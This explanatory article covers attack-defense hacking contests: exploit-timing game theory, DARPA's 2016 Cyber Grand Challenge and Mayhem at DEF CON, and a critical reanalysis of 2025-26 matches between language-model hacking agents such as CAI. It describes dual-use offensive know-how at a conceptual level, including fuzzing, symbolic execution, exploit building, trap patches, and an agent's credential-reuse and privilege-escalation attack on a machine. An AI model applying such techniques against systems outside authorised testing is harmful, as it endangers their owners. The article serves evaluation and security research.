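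Neither player knows whether the other has found the flaw, so each keeps an estimate. Let $b$ be the probability that the opponent already knows it, $p$ the chance that the opponent finds it independently in a given round, and $q$ the chance that the opponent detects an attack and can reuse the exploit, which Bao and colleagues call a ricochet. After a round without an attack, the new estimate is

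$$b'=1-(1-b)(1-p)$$

After a round in which the player attacks but doesn't learn whether the opponent detected it, the estimate is

$$b'=1-(1-b)(1-p)(1-q)$$

In one of their examples, $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.9. Starting from zero, the probability that the opponent has the exploit rises to 50% if the player waits and to 95% if the player attacks.

The researchers then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. They worked backward from the last round, choosing the best action in each situation while assuming the opponent would do the same.

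In that example, the first player did best by publishing a patch and attacking two rounds later. It gained only 1 point a round from attacking and could lose 20 to an opponent who was good at copying. But the first player patched much faster, so after two rounds it was safe while many of the opponent's machines were still vulnerable.

In a second example, both players did best by patching and never attacking, contrary to the 2010 result. Both attacked when Bao and colleagues removed the possibility of copying, and if one player's patching was slowed instead, the other attacked. Deterrence in this example required both the threat of copying and fast patching. Bao and colleagues also found that players were more aggressive in shorter games, where they had less to lose from later retaliation.

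Bao and colleagues tested their model on data from DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. The third-place team, Shellphish, had attacked and patched as soon as it could. The researchers estimated each side's skills from the first 15 of 95 rounds, then used their method to choose Shellphish's actions for the rest. Shellphish's calculated score rose from 254,452 to 268,543, which would have been enough for second place and another $250,000 in prize money. In a separate test on 11 programs in the last rounds, the score rose on five and fell on none.

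These gains of about 5.5% are weaker evidence for strategic play than they appear, because the other teams' actions stayed as they were in 2016. Real opponents might have responded to the new strategy. The researchers also had to simplify the model for the tournament, treating all the other teams as one player and considering only the current round. Holding an exploit can help only in later rounds, so the test can't show whether it is worthwhile. The improvement they describe came from withdrawing patches whose harm to availability outweighed their likely benefit.

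The full model also leaves out much of a contest. It assumes that both players know each other's skills and never pretend to be weaker than they are. It treats each flaw separately, whereas a real team may have to choose between patching one service and attacking another. Its scoring is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss, and patching never earns anything.

Bao later joined Order of the Overflow. The group's stealth port let an attacker reduce $q$ in her model to zero by giving up half the reward.

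### How lost points show on the scoreboard

A detailed scoreboard lists each service's attack and defense points by round, and some contests add availability. The common mistakes leave different patterns:

| What happens | What the scoreboard shows |
|---|---|
| A team leaves a known flaw open | It stops earning defense points on that service while patched teams continue to earn them |
| A patch breaks the service | Availability falls when the patch goes in, even if nobody attacks; if organizers reject the patch beforehand, defense losses simply continue |
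| A patch blocks one input but leaves the flaw | Defense recovers for a few rounds and then falls again |
| An exploit is unreliable | Attack points from the same opponent come and go |
| Opponents patch | Attack points disappear one opponent at a time |
| Rivals copy an exploit | Several teams start scoring on the service soon after the first attack |
| A team installs a rival's patch with a backdoor | The rival can still steal its flags after others have lost access |
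| A team holds an exploit too long | No attack points, just as if it had never found the flaw |

These patterns are clues rather than proof, since two teams may find the same flaw independently within minutes of each other.

A team's total score doesn't show how well it did at attack and defense separately, and at DEF CON it also includes a third kind of task. In King of the Hill, teams compete for the best solution to a shared problem, such as the shortest program that does a certain job. Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018* (2018) lists the three scores separately. A0E beat HITCON in both attack (275 to 215) and defense (400 to 328), but HITCON finished higher, with 726 points to 712, because it did much better at King of the Hill.

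The number of stolen flags can be just as misleading. In 2021 the team StarBugs stole 2,707 flags, four more than the winner, but finished fourth. Attack points made up only 35% of the score that year, and flags stolen through the stealth port were worth half as much. All 16 finalists stole flags and had some stolen, so breaking into other teams' services did not by itself distinguish an entrant from the rest.

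## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge and Mayhem's match against human teams

On 4 August 2016, seven machines competed in an attack-defense game in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. The next day it entered the DEF CON final against 14 human teams and came last. Its win over the other machines is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because under the scoring rules a machine that did nothing would probably have come third.

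### Seven machines and a simplified operating system

More than 100 teams signed up, and DARPA chose the finalists in a qualifying round in June 2015. The finalists ranged from a two-person team at the University of Idaho to engineers from the defense contractor Raytheon. Communications of the ACM puts the challenge's total budget at $55 million.

DARPA provided each team with 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores, according to *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018). The article is by members of Shellphish, a team from the University of California at Santa Barbara, and is named after their machine. During the game, the servers stood on a stage, and the builders could watch but not intervene. The servers had no connection to outside networks, so a robot carried data out on Blu-ray discs. The 96 rounds took a little over nine hours, based on the start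 and end times in *Cyber Grand Challenge*, Lunge Technology's archive of the event. Some accounts give 95 rounds because the numbering starts at zero.

The services ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA made for the contest. Programs use system calls to get things such as memory or network data from the operating system. DECREE has seven system calls, while Linux has more than 300. A DECREE program can send and receive data but can't open a file. Tools that analyze programs have to imitate the effect of every system call, so having only seven saved the teams a lot of tedious work. But because DECREE is so much simpler than Linux, the results are weak evidence of how the machines would have handled ordinary software.

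The machines attacked each other only through the organizers, who received each exploit and ran it against the rival's copy of the service. To score, an exploit had to either crash the program with two values inside the processor set as the organizers demanded, which represented taking control, or read four bytes from a secret area of memory, which represented stealing data. To patch a service, a machine uploaded a complete replacement program. The service then went offline for a round, and every rival could download and study the replacement.

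### How the machines found flaws and built exploits

The machines received compiled programs without source code and looked for flaws mainly by fuzzing and symbolic execution. Suppose a program reads a number $x$ and enters a faulty routine only if $3x+7=3{,}007$. A fuzzer that tries random 32-bit numbers has about one chance in 4.3 billion of finding the right one per attempt. A symbolic execution tool treats $x$ as an unknown, records each condition on the way to the faulty routine, and uses a solver to find a number that meets them all. In this case, the solver immediately finds $x=1{,}000$.

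Symbolic execution is slow on large programs because every branch can double the number of paths to follow. Thirty branches in a row can give more than a billion paths.

*Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes how Mechanical Phish alternated between fuzzing and symbolic execution. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, explored the program. When it found an input that reached new code, a symbolic execution tool called angr retraced that input, looked for branches that no earlier input had taken, and calculated an input that would take one. The fuzzer then continued from there. Because angr followed only the paths that AFL had selected, it had far fewer to analyze.

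Mayhem also combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018), who runs ForAllSecure, reports that fuzzing found 67% of the flaws Mayhem found and symbolic execution 33%. He adds that the symbolic tool often reached a promising piece of code and handed it to the fuzzer, which then found the flaw. The 33% therefore understates how much symbolic execution helped.

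After finding a crash, Mechanical Phish had to turn it into an exploit, which it did without determining the cause. One tool changed the input a byte at a time to find which bytes ended up in the processor values it needed to control. A slower tool used angr to work out formulas connecting the input to the program's memory, then used a solver to find an input that produced the required values. A third tool looked for programs that leaked secret data without crashing.

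Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but built only 15 exploits. A leftover line of test code made one tool reject every service that consisted of several programs, and Shellphish never found all the other causes of the shortfall. Mechanical Phish still exploited more services than any other machine. One of the seven machines also found a copy of a notorious flaw in the mail program Sendmail that researchers had studied to learn why automatic tools kept missing it.

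### Patching without source code

The machines had no source code to edit, so they had to rewrite the compiled programs. Mechanical Phish had two ways of doing this. It could insert a jump to extra code and a jump back, which seldom broke anything but slowed the program down. Or it could convert the whole program into assembly language (a readable form of the processor's instructions), make the changes there and convert it back. The second method produced a faster program but was a little more likely to break it. Mechanical Phish tried this faster method first and used jumps only when the conversion failed.

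Most of Mechanical Phish's changes were general protections that didn't require knowing a program's specific flaw. For example, when a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to afterwards, and many exploits overwrite that address. Mechanical Phish scrambled the stored address with a random number, so an attacker who overwrote it could no longer choose where the program went next. Shellphish had also planned patches for specific flaws but didn't have enough people to finish them.

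The organizers had hoped for patches that fixed specific bugs. To discourage general protections, they deducted points if a patch used more than 5% extra time or memory. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) describes how this failed. Many of the programs were tiny, so the organizers had padded each one with a PDF file and code that read through it at startup. A machine that removed the padding could add general protections and still make the program faster than the original.

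Mayhem added general protections and inserted checks at the flaws it had found. It tested each version on inputs it had generated for that program, to see whether the program still worked and how much slower it ran. If a patch slowed the program by more than 5%, Brumley writes, it could be better to keep running the flawed original unless someone seemed to be attacking it.

### When a patch was worth its cost

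In every round, a machine earned points separately for each service:

$$\text{score}=\text{availability}\times\text{security}\times\text{evaluation}\times100$$

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and here also reflected how much time and memory the service used. Security was 2 if no opponent exploited the service that round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six opponents whose copies the machine exploited. A machine with a perfectly available, unexploited service and an exploit that worked on three opponents earned 1 × 2 × 1.5 × 100, or 300 points. A machine that did nothing earned 200 if nobody exploited its copy and 100 if somebody did.

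Suppose that in each round there is a probability $p$ that some opponent can exploit an unpatched service. Without a patch, the average security factor is $1\times p+2\times(1-p)$, or $2-p$. A patch that blocks every exploit raises it to 2, but if the patch leaves an availability of $a$, the machine keeps only that share of its points. The patch pays only if $2a>2-p$, or

$$a>1-\frac{p}{2}$$

If $p$ is 0.2, the patched service must keep more than 90% of its availability.

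This leaves out the round offline. Team Shellphish confirm that availability fell to zero for a round after each patch, and the team's own exploits for that service stopped too. If $n$ rounds remain, including the one offline, the patched service earns points in only $n-1$ of them, so the condition becomes

$$a>\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right)\frac{n}{n-1}$$

With $p$ at 0.2 and ten rounds left, the right-hand side is exactly 1, so even a perfect patch only breaks even. With 20 rounds left, it falls to about 0.95, so a slightly imperfect patch can still break even.

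The real figures were close to these. A contest player called fuzyll (2016) analyzed the data DARPA published after the event. Counting each service once for every round it was in play gives 1,422 service-rounds. An exploit worked against at least one machine in 259 of them, so $p$ was about 0.18. A service stayed in play for 17 rounds on average, and a typical patch with 15 rounds left had to keep 97% of availability to be worth installing.

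But Price and colleagues report that the machines proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 services. Patching any of the other 62 lost points without preventing an exploit. If an opponent was exploiting a service every round, a patch with ten rounds left was worthwhile as long as the service kept at least 56% of its availability. The best plan was to patch only services under attack, but the machines had no reliable way to identify them, because a crash might be a failed exploit, a successful one or an accident.

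Shellphish had expected opponents to exploit about 70% of the services and decided to patch everything. If 70% had been the chance of an exploit in each round, patching everything would have been sound, because a patch with 15 rounds left would have been worthwhile if it kept at least about 70% of availability. Its system, Mechanical Phish, produced patches for 78 services and had to withdraw 17 of them, 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they slowed it too much. A timing error made it submit some patches more than once, bringing the total to 107 submissions. It lost about 17,000 points from the rounds offline alone, more than the gap between it and first place.

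### How Mayhem won

The last column of the table compares each score with fuzyll's estimate of the do-nothing baseline (258,500), which is the score of an entrant that leaves its services untouched and attacks no one. The counts of flags and of service-rounds lost come from Team Shellphish.

| Machine | Team | Score | Flags captured | Service-rounds lost to attackers | Compared with doing nothing |
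|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 187 | 160 | +11,542 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 214 | 61 | +3,536 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 402 | 68 | −4,048 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 | 265 | 87 | −6,741 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 392 | 104 | −10,966 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 22 | 189 | −12,063 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 | 210 | 127 | −22,252 |

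Mechanical Phish captured more than twice as many flags as Mayhem and lost far fewer service-rounds, but it finished 15,590 points behind because it lost more points to broken patches and rounds offline. A team gained between about 17 and 33 points per flag, depending on whether its own copy of the program was secure that round, and lost 100 when an opponent exploited its copy. At those values, Mayhem would have scored at most about 274,600 points with perfect availability, so it lost no more than 4,600 to broken patches and rounds offline. The same calculation gives a loss of at least 29,800 for Mechanical Phish. By Shellphish's count, Mayhem patched only 10 programs.

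Some of Mechanical Phish's loss came from a single patch. After Mechanical Phish replaced one program in round 39, the measured performance of its other patched services collapsed, and it withdrew all their patches, which caused more downtime. Over the next three rounds it scored 4,892 points less than an entrant that did nothing, which was more than its whole shortfall at the end. Shellphish treats this as a problem with the organizers' measurements. Price and colleagues describe what seems to be the same episode and call it self-inflicted, because one program used too much processor time and slowed the others on the same server.

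Mayhem won even though it stopped playing before the end. It captured its last flag in round 49, and fuzyll writes that it did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds because it was taking too long to receive data. The scores support this account, since in every round from 71 to 94 Mayhem earned exactly what an entrant that did nothing would have earned. It was 11,701 points above that baseline after the first 30 rounds and 11,542 above it after the remaining 66. If Mayhem had kept patching, it might have scored less.

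### The do-nothing baseline

To get the figure of 258,500, fuzyll gave an imaginary entrant 200 points for each service in each round, or 100 if any machine's exploit had worked against any other machine that round. Only Mayhem and Xandra scored more, so a team could have won the $750,000 third prize by connecting a machine with no software on it.

Shellphish's own calculation gave a score of 255,678, also enough for third place. Shellphish used a harsher rule, counting a service as exploited for the rest of its time in play once an exploit had succeeded against it.

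The analysis by fuzyll assumes that the organizers' score for each round is correct, because fuzyll could not audit every score. It may also miss exploits for services that every opponent had already patched. These exploits would have left no successful attacks in the data, but they would still have worked on an entrant that never patched.

The missing exploits probably don't change the result. The do-nothing entrant would have needed to lose another 41 service-rounds, on top of the 259, to fall behind Mechanical Phish. An exploit could fail against everyone only if all the attacker's opponents had protected that service, and Mayhem protected just ten. Both calculations also leave the real machines' scores unchanged, which is a larger source of uncertainty. The others would have captured more flags from a permanently unpatched opponent, and Mechanical Phish, which had the most exploits, might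 have gained enough to keep third place.

Measurement error could also have affected the scores. Team Shellphish compared availability in the first round of each service, when all seven machines were still running the same unpatched programs. The averages ranged from 99.85% for Jima to 98.24% for Mechanical Phish. Over a whole game, a difference of 1.6 percentage points is worth about 4,000 points, nearly the gap between Mechanical Phish's score and the baseline.

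Fuzyll blames the difficulty of the problem and the unfinished state of the machines rather than the design of the game. On this view, DARPA wanted machines that understood a flaw well enough to prove and repair it, and the rules rewarded those that could do both. An entrant that does nothing loses points only when its opponents find exploits, so this baseline would become less of a problem as machines improved.

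That defense is partly fair. A do-nothing entrant would have scored zero in the qualifying round, where the organizers tested every program against their own exploits. They dropped those exploits for the final because they expected patches to change so much during play that prepared exploits would stop working. Price and colleagues now say that keeping them might have encouraged the teams to defend more and let them show more of their patching ability. Whoever is to blame, the final score measures defense poorly, because 62 of the services were never successfully attacked and a machine lost points for protecting them well.

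Shellphish also calculated that Mechanical Phish would have scored 267,065 and come second if it had never patched. By the same calculation, it would have scored 271,506 and won if it had patched each service only after attacking it, on the assumption that opponents would soon copy the exploit. That is only about 1,500 points more than Mayhem, and the estimate leaves out any extra points the other machines might have scored by attacking the services Mechanical Phish would have left unpatched.

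### Traps and counterattacks

The rules allowed each machine's opponents to respond to it, and some did. *DARPA CGC Recap*, a post on a security mailing list, describes two machines that responded to each other over several rounds. One broke into a service with an exploit that disguised the address of the data it was stealing. In the shortest possible time, the other sent a patch that stopped the service from running code in the memory the exploit used. Nobody watching knew why the machines behaved as they did, and neither did some of their builders.

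The machines otherwise responded very little to their opponents. Shellphish thought its rivals' patched programs were too dangerous to analyze in depth and knew of no team that did so. Price and colleagues found no case in which a machine exploited a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by accident.

The danger was real, because teams had put traps in their patches. One team added a fake flaw to most of its programs. The flaw looked easy to exploit in the usual analysis tools, but attackers could never reach it on the contest's hardware. Several machines wasted exploits on it. Shellphish wrote code that froze a common analysis tool. The organizers used the same tool for their live graphics, some of which failed in front of the audience. Another team's exploits captured a flag and then put the victim's program into an endless loop, which could slow the victim's other services and reduce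 its availability.

People had devised all these tricks beforehand, and no machine invented a deception during the game. Several machines were deceived, however, as opponents that follow fixed rules are likely to be.

### Mayhem at DEF CON

The DEF CON final began the day after the machines' game and ran for about 48 hours. Its organizers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS), had changed the game so that a machine could take part. LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) and its earlier announcements describe the changes. All the services ran on DECREE. Human teams normally controlled their own servers, but this time every team uploaded patches and exploits to the scoring system through the same interface the machines had used, and under the same rules for patches.

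These changes suited Mayhem, which could not have played on an ordinary system. They also helped the human teams, because LegitBS announced the platform a year ahead. In earlier years teams had to guess what the services would run on, and fuzyll points out in *ctf is dead long live ctf* that a wrong guess wasted much of their preparation. Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), from Carnegie Mellon University, used the year's notice to build a small fuzzing system of its own.

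PPP won with 113,555 points, ahead of the runner-up's 98,891. Mayhem came last of the 15 teams with 72,047, as Mike Walker of DARPA had predicted. The team above it, 侍, had 73,368 and the tenth-placed team had 78,044, so the lower half of the field was much closer to Mayhem than to PPP. LegitBS reports that Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game, and Brumley says it was beating some of them on two of the three days.

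The close scores may overstate Mayhem's ability. Entrants in this format earn points just for keeping their services running, and LegitBS's published results didn't include the score a team would have earned by doing nothing. Mayhem scored 63% as many points as the winner, but that doesn't mean it had 63% of the winner's ability.

In *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a ForAllSecure podcast, Vamosi interviewed four people who had worked on Mayhem, played for PPP, or done both. Several things went wrong for Mayhem. DARPA's organizers worried that details of their system might leak, so LegitBS had to build a separate one meant to behave the same way, and nobody had tested Mayhem on it.

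The most damaging difference was in the recordings of network traffic, which had the sender and receiver reversed, so that an attack by PPP on Mayhem looked like an attack by Mayhem on PPP. The human players noticed the error and swapped the labels. Mayhem had no way to detect it, and couldn't learn from other teams' exploits until Alex Rebert, the captain of its team, spent a night correcting the problem by hand. Afterwards it found a few more crashes. The repair also means that Mayhem had human help for part of the game.

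A scoring fault affected everyone. LegitBS had told some teams it would rerun their exploits every round, but it didn't. It recalculated the scores after the event, but the new scores can't reflect the decisions teams would have made if they had seen correct results during play. The podcast says Mayhem finished only 300 points behind the next team, but the gap in the recalculated scores is 1,321.

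ForAllSecure's staff attribute the result only partly to technical problems. The machines' final had 82 services, which one of the players describes as easy to slightly hard, while DEF CON had about a dozen, all very hard. Mayhem could examine many programs at once, but this helped little in a game with so few services.

Still, Mayhem impressed its opponents at times. One service had a flaw that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place. PPP's players could make the program crash but thought an exploit would be very tedious to build. George Hotz, known for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, was working on it for PPP when Mayhem attacked the team through the same flaw. The zero byte changed a stored address, which made the program restore the wrong values to its variables and let Mayhem take control. Brumley attributes this to how precisely Mayhem tracked the program's state.

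PPP and other teams also copied Mayhem's patches. They thought the patches were good, and PPP's players knew Mayhem well enough to be sure the patches contained no back door. Some of those players had worked on Mayhem for two years, and Brumley was PPP's faculty mentor. PPP therefore knew both the platform and its machine opponent better than any other team did, which may explain part of its large lead.

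The match provides limited evidence about whether machines could beat people at hacking in 2016. Mayhem could break into services run by some of the best human teams in the world, and it occasionally did so before they did, but over two days it did worse than all of them. It is unknown how well Mayhem would have done on a system that worked properly, and one of the players who helped build it says the same. The match also doesn't show how Mayhem would have done against average professionals, because none took part.

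The match also doesn't settle whether people and machines do better together. One team played alongside its machine from the Cyber Grand Challenge and finished tenth. Based on that placing, the team must have been Shellphish. Rebert raised the usual problem with mixed teams, that nobody can say how much the machine contributed.

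## Language-model agents in attack-defense games

Almost all the published attack-defense results for language-model agents come from Alias Robotics, the maker of CAI. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its researchers and their university partners reported three sets of matches. CAI played on at least one side of every match, and no human team took part.

The matches also left out much of a normal attack-defense game. Each had only two teams, so neither team could copy a third team's exploit or patch. A team earned points for a flag only once, so an exploit earned no more points after its first success.

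### The 23 battlegrounds

Balassone and colleagues ran 23 matches on Hack The Box's Battlegrounds, which closed in June 2025. Each team ran two agents at the same time, one attacking and one defending. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In each 15-minute match, a team could earn 100 points for a flag that an ordinary user could read, 200 for one that only the administrator could read, and up to 200 for keeping its own services available.

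The most complete attack was on a machine called Jayne. The attacking agent found a file server that let anyone log in, and downloaded a record of commands typed on the machine. The record contained a database password, which also worked for remote login. After taking the user's flag, the agent noticed that the machine ran Python with the administrator's rights, and used this to read the administrator's flag. No other team captured one.

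Thirteen of the 46 teams broke into the opposing machine, and six captured a user's flag. Twelve matches were draws. Balassone and colleagues attribute three of the 11 wins to captured flags, but only the Jayne match was won that way. In the other two, each team captured one flag, and the team with better availability won.

As in the Cyber Grand Challenge, doing nothing would have been a good strategy. A team that left its machine alone would have scored 200 if the machine kept running normally. Only five of the 46 teams scored more than that, and 17 scored less.

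### How the defenders' lead disappeared

The agents appeared much better at defending than attacking when defensive success was defined loosely, but the table shows that their defensive success rate falls as the definition becomes stricter. The last column gives the p-value from Fisher's exact test comparing each rate with the rate of initial access. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two true rates were equal.

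| What the team achieved | Teams, out of 46 | Rate | 95% confidence interval | p-value against initial access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access to the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% | 17.3% to 42.5% | |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40.2% to 67.8% | 0.019 |
| Patched and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% | 13.9% to 37.9% | 0.81 |
| Patched, kept full availability and kept the enemy out | 7 | 15.2% | 7.6% to 28.2% | 0.21 |

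Most of the drop comes from availability. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and broke something the organizers tested. Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 lost availability points, compared with only seven of the 21 that patched nothing.

The patches also had no visible effect on break-ins. Attackers got into eight of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something, and five of the 21 others. The patches may still have helped, because an attacker may have got in before the patch, and an obvious flaw is easier for both sides to find. But a defender that fixes one hole and leaves another open counts as having patched, so the 54.3% patching rate overstates how well the agents protected their machines.

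The comparison also depends on how strictly each side's success is defined. The researchers made the test harder for defenders but kept initial access as the measure for attackers. If attacks counted only when they captured a user's flag, the attackers' rate would fall to 13%, slightly below the strictest measure of defense. If defenders only had to finish the match without a break-in, their rate would be 72%, mostly because so many attackers failed.

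### What 23 matches can support

Even the defenders' initial lead is less certain than the p-value of 0.019 suggests. The test treats the 46 teams as independent, which Balassone and colleagues call conservative because it ignores the pairing of attack and defense results. But the two teams in a match had identical machines, so when a flaw was easy to patch, both teams tended to patch it. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both teams patched something or neither did.

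Some machines also appeared in more than one match. The study's text gives the number as three, but its list of matches shows four, and these account for 14 of the 25 patches. A permutation test on the published results can allow for this repetition. The test randomly swaps the attack and patching results within each match to see how often a gap as large as the real one arises by chance. The p-value is about 0.05 if each match counts as one observation, and about 0.2 if each machine does.

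The tests with stricter definitions of successful defense found no significant difference, but that isn't evidence that attackers and defenders were equally good. When defenders had to patch and keep full availability, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favor to 22 in the attackers'. With the strictest definition, the attackers could have been ahead by as much as 30 points.

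The study can't refute the view that AI helps attackers more than defenders, because it can't rule out a large advantage for attackers. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites it as an empirical refutation of that view. The study does show that a count of patches is a poor measure of defense, and that these agents often broke their own services.

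The agents weren't fully autonomous. CAI had trouble setting up the connection that lets an attacker control a machine after breaking in, so people steered it toward other methods. They also redirected defending agents that had strayed from their task. All the machines ran Linux and the agents all used the same model, so the rates may not apply to other operating systems or newer models.

### The CAIBench matches

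*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* compares different models in the same kind of match. The company's alias1 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines of increasing difficulty, with 20 minutes per machine. All three models ran inside CAI. Each team again had an attacker and a defender, but this time the two shared what they learned.

| alias1's opponent | Machines won | Tied | Lost |
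|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Too few of these matches were decisive to establish which model was best. The model alias1 beat GPT-5 and lost to Claude on the easy machine Cowsay, but lost to GPT-5 and beat Claude on Fortress, the hardest machine.

A team could also win a machine without breaking in, if its opponent's service failed more often than its own. The organizers tested each service every minute, awarding 13 points if it worked and deducting 5 if it failed. Twenty successful tests earned 260 points, nearly as much as the 300 for both flags.

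Match timelines show that both sides struggled. Attackers captured few flags, and many services malfunctioned or went down. The timelines record when a service failed but not why, so the cause could have been an attack or a defender's own changes.

The researchers conclude that the models had reached a reasoning threshold that current designs can't cross under adversarial pressure. That conclusion is far too strong to draw from one match per machine with a 20-minute limit, and the results are weak evidence about later models. On the Cybench set of puzzles, alias1 solved 14 of 33, while alias2, which the company released in January 2026, solved 25. Cybench's targets are static, so these scores don't show how much better alias2 would do in a match, but they make it risky to treat the 2025 results as a limit.

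A second set of matches compared complete agents on the two easiest machines, Cowsay and Pingpong. CAI with alias1 played Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Qwen Code. CAI took about 57% of the points against both Claude Code and Codex, a much smaller lead than the claimed 2.6 times the score of the next best agent. That claim is based on CAI's best scores across four matchups and each rival's score from its only matchup, so the share of points within each matchup is a fairer measure.

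### Adding game theory

Like the models of when to use an exploit, the method that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published in January 2026 looks for a Nash equilibrium. It is called Generative Cut-the-Rope, and it adds a planning step to CAI while the agent is working:

1. A language model reads the agent's log and draws an attack graph. The points on the graph are things the agent has found, such as a web server, a database or a flaw. The arrows are steps an attacker could take from one to the next.
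2. Software cleans up the graph. It ignores routes that go in circles, removes dead ends that don't lead to a flaw, and connects everything to a single starting point.
3. The software scores each step by the number of messages, the amount of text and the money the agent needed to reach the next flaw. A step that used a tenth of the text in the log scores 0.9 on that measure, so a higher score means an easier step. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the formulas and a table agree on this reading.
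4. An algorithm works out which routes an attacker should take and which points a defender should watch.
5. A language model turns the result into short written advice, which goes into the agent's standing instructions. The cycle repeats after every five of the agent's interactions, or roughly 80 uses of a tool.

The fourth step treats the contest as a game of hide-and-seek. The attacker moves along a route toward a target, and the defender looks at one point at a time without knowing where the attacker is. The defender's chance of catching the attacker is

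$$U=\sum_c \sigma(c)\,P(c)$$

where $\sigma(c)$ is the probability that the defender looks at point $c$ and $P(c)$ is the probability that the attacker is there. In the experiments, the attacker advances two steps on average between looks.

Suppose a route has four points, starting with the attacker's current position. In the model, the attacker is at those points with probabilities of about 16%, 32%, 32% and 21%. A defender who knew the route could watch the second point and catch the attacker 32% of the time. But if there are two separate routes like this, a defender who always watches the first route will never catch an attacker on the second. The defender does best by choosing between the routes at random, which gives a 16% chance of catching the attacker on either one. The attacker should also choose at random, because a predictable attacker would be easier to catch.

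The model simplifies the attack-defense game. Its defender only watches for intruders, whereas the defending agents in the game also repair flaws and have to keep services running. The graph contains only what the agent has already found, so the advice can't direct it to undiscovered flaws.

### What the 2:1 ratio counts

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the method in matches on Cowsay and Pingpong. Both teams used alias1, but only one had the advice. The table gives that team's results against the other.

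| Who received the advice | Cowsay: won / lost | Pingpong: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33.3% / 42.9% | 19% / 23.8% |
| Defender only | 57.1% / 28.6% | 25% / 15% |
| Both, with separate graphs | 52.9% / 23.5% | 13.6% / 31.8% |
| Both, sharing one graph and all context | 38.1% / 33.3% | 52.4% / 28.6% |

The advertised 2:1 advantage comes from the last row on Pingpong, where the team won 52.4% of matches and lost 28.6%, a ratio of about 1.8 to 1. On Cowsay, the same team won only slightly more often than it lost. The paper gives 25 matches for each pairing, but the percentages fit 21 per game instead, with 11 wins and six losses on Pingpong and eight wins and seven losses on Cowsay. The combined record is 19 wins, 13 losses and 10 ties, or about 1.5 wins per loss.

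Two equally good teams could easily produce such results. With ties excluded, they would split 17 matches 11 to 6 or more unevenly about a third of the time. A split of 19 to 13 or more uneven would occur 38% of the time.

The team that advised only its defender did at least as well against the unadvised team as the team that advised both agents. Its percentages fit 17 wins and nine losses across the two machines, a ratio of 1.9 to 1. The results therefore don't show that advising both agents is better.

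Attackers seemed to do worse with advice, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suspect that attackers kept trying a route after it had stopped working because they gave more weight to the advice in their standing instructions than to what they were seeing. If so, competing against an opponent who responds reveals a weakness that a fixed puzzle would not.

In the strongest result from these matches, both teams received game-theoretic advice, and the team whose agents shared everything beat the team whose agents worked separately by 55% to 15% on Cowsay and 42.9% to 14.3% on Pingpong. Sharing makes sense here because the two teams' machines are identical, so the defender should patch any flaw that the attacker finds in the opponent's machine. But since both teams had the advice, this result can't show that the advice helped. Testing that would require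 a pair of agents that shared everything and received no advice.

The researchers report another doubling in success rate, based on 44 attempts to break into a single practice system that had a well-known flaw from 2014 and no live defender. The rate rose from 20% for agents that received game-theoretic advice from a fixed template to 42.9% for agents that received it from a language model. Agents without any advice succeeded in two of 15 attempts, compared with six of 14 for those advised by a language model. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.11 for that difference, so the sample is too small to tell whether it is real.

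### What the matches say about human opponents

*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* repeats the 2:1 figure and concludes that such agents have "reasoning capabilities that exceed humans". The matches provide no evidence for this, because both sides were versions of the same AI. One version could beat the other by two to one whether both would lose to every competent human team or beat them all.

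Human opponents might exploit an agent's habits or set traps for it, but 15 minutes gives them little time to understand an unfamiliar machine. Matches between AI agents can't show which of these differences would matter more.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers were testing their own product, CAI. They chose the machines, opponents and measures, and built all ten CAIBench machines. They published unfavorable results, including the losses to GPT-5 and the finding that advice did not help attackers. The main problems are that the headline figures come from the most favorable comparisons and that no outside group appears to have repeated the matches.

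### AI in contests between human teams

In contests between human teams, the known uses of language-model agents are as tools. The clearest case is Blue Water, which won LiveCTF, the one-against-one side event at the 2025 DEF CON final. SRLabs reports that its agent solved three challenges by itself over the five matches. In one match, the human player was still working on a challenge after the agent had solved it and submitted the flag.

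Blue Water revealed little about its setup. SRLabs' author concluded from the video streams that the setup was based on Devin, a commercial AI software engineer, and that about ten agents ran in parallel. Some players thought this bordered on cheating, but the rules allowed it.

Blue Water also came second in the contest overall, but the three challenges don't show how much the agent contributed to that result, because they were puzzles and not part of the attack-defense game. Such an agent could help a team find flaws in the main game too, but it isn't known whether Blue Water used one there or how much it helped.

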